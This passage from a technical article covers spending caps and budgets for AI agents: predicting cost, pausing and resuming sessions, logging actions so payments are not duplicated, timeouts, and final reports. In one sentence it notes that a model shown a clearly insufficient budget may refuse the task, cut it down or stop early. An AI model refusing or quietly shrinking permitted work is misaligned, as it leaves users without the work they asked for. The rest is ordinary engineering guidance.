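Developers can estimate the typical cost of a new task from one cheap trial. Smékal ran each problem once with a full description at low effort, for about 11 cents, and used patterns from the other four problems to predict that problem's average cost under every other setting. The median error was 36%, compared with 161% without the trial. Multiplying the prediction by 1.9 covered the average cost in 90% of settings. A spending cap must also allow for variation between runs. If the prediction error and this variation are independent and roughly follow a bell curve,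 a cap at about four times the prediction would cover 99% of runs.

These multipliers are probably too low for harder work. The agent solved four of the five problems at least 98% of the time, so the data contain few of the long, unsuccessful runs that make costs unpredictable. A developer should measure completed runs of the actual job and recalculate the multipliers after changing the model or its effort level.

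A generous spending cap costs little. Suppose a task normally costs $1 and varies as Smékal found. Raising the cap from $2 to $4 adds at most $2 to the cost of each runaway, and it keeps about ten healthy runs in every thousand from being cut off. The same reasoning doesn't apply to harmful actions. Raising a cap on payments to one supplier from one to two allows the duplicate payment that the cap should prevent. An agent can therefore have a loose limit on the cost of a run and a strict one on payments or deletions.

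Telling the model its budget can help it finish in time. Anthropic's task budgets show the model a countdown of its remaining tokens, though it may occasionally exceed the budget. If the budget is clearly too small, the model may refuse the task, cut it down or stop early. Anthropic suggests starting from the 99th percentile of past token use. A hard cap at that level would by definition stop one run in a hundred, or ten a day for a company with 1,000 daily runs.

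### Stopping with the work saved

Stopping a run by mistake costs much less if someone can resume it. If the program throws away the work, the customer pays for the stopped run and then for a complete new one. If the program saves the context and files, the main extra cost is usually storing the context in the cache again, which is about $2 for a context of 200,000 tokens on Fable 5.2.

Anthropic's hosted service pauses a session when it reaches its budget and keeps its history and files. Each thread can finish its current request first, so a session with a 50-cent cap might stop at 53 cents. The paused session refuses new messages but still records results from tools that were already running, without calling the model. If the developer raises or removes the budget, the session continues. Docker's agent stops and shows which limit it reached, and the user has to edit a settings file to raise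 that limit.

An action can succeed after the agent has stopped, so the program needs to accept late results. Suppose an agent is paying 40 invoices and reaches its cap during the 23rd payment. If the program cuts the connection before the result arrives and later restarts the job, the agent may pay that supplier twice.

One way to prevent this is to write each action to a permanent log before starting it and add the result afterwards. When the run stops, the log shows 22 completed payments, one that started but has no result, and 17 that never began. The program or a person can look up the uncertain payment at the bank, using the invoice number that serves as its idempotency key. A resumed run then starts with the first unpaid invoice. If the bank can't confirm whether the payment went through, the agent should leave that invoice for a person and continue with the others.

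The model's context should also show that a turn was interrupted. In *fix: prevent repeating interrupted turns*, Graika, jif-oai and Traut describe a change to Codex that adds a hidden note to the conversation after a user interrupts a turn. They also added a test to check that later turns don't repeat the interrupted turn's effects. The note can reduce accidental repeats, but the model could still misread it, so a payment tool should also check the log.

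Docker's agent checks its time limit only between turns and lets a running tool finish, which avoids interrupting a payment partway through. But if the tool hangs, the time limit never takes effect. Each tool therefore needs its own timeout, and the program should record a timed-out payment as uncertain instead of failed.

An agent that spends its whole budget on the task has nothing left to report where it stopped, so a developer can reserve a small amount for a final report. On Fable 5.2, a 1,000-token report costs about 8 cents with a 200,000-token context in the cache, but just over $2 if the cache has expired. The program can avoid the higher cost by requesting the report as soon as it halts the work, with all tools switched off so that the agent can't start anything new.
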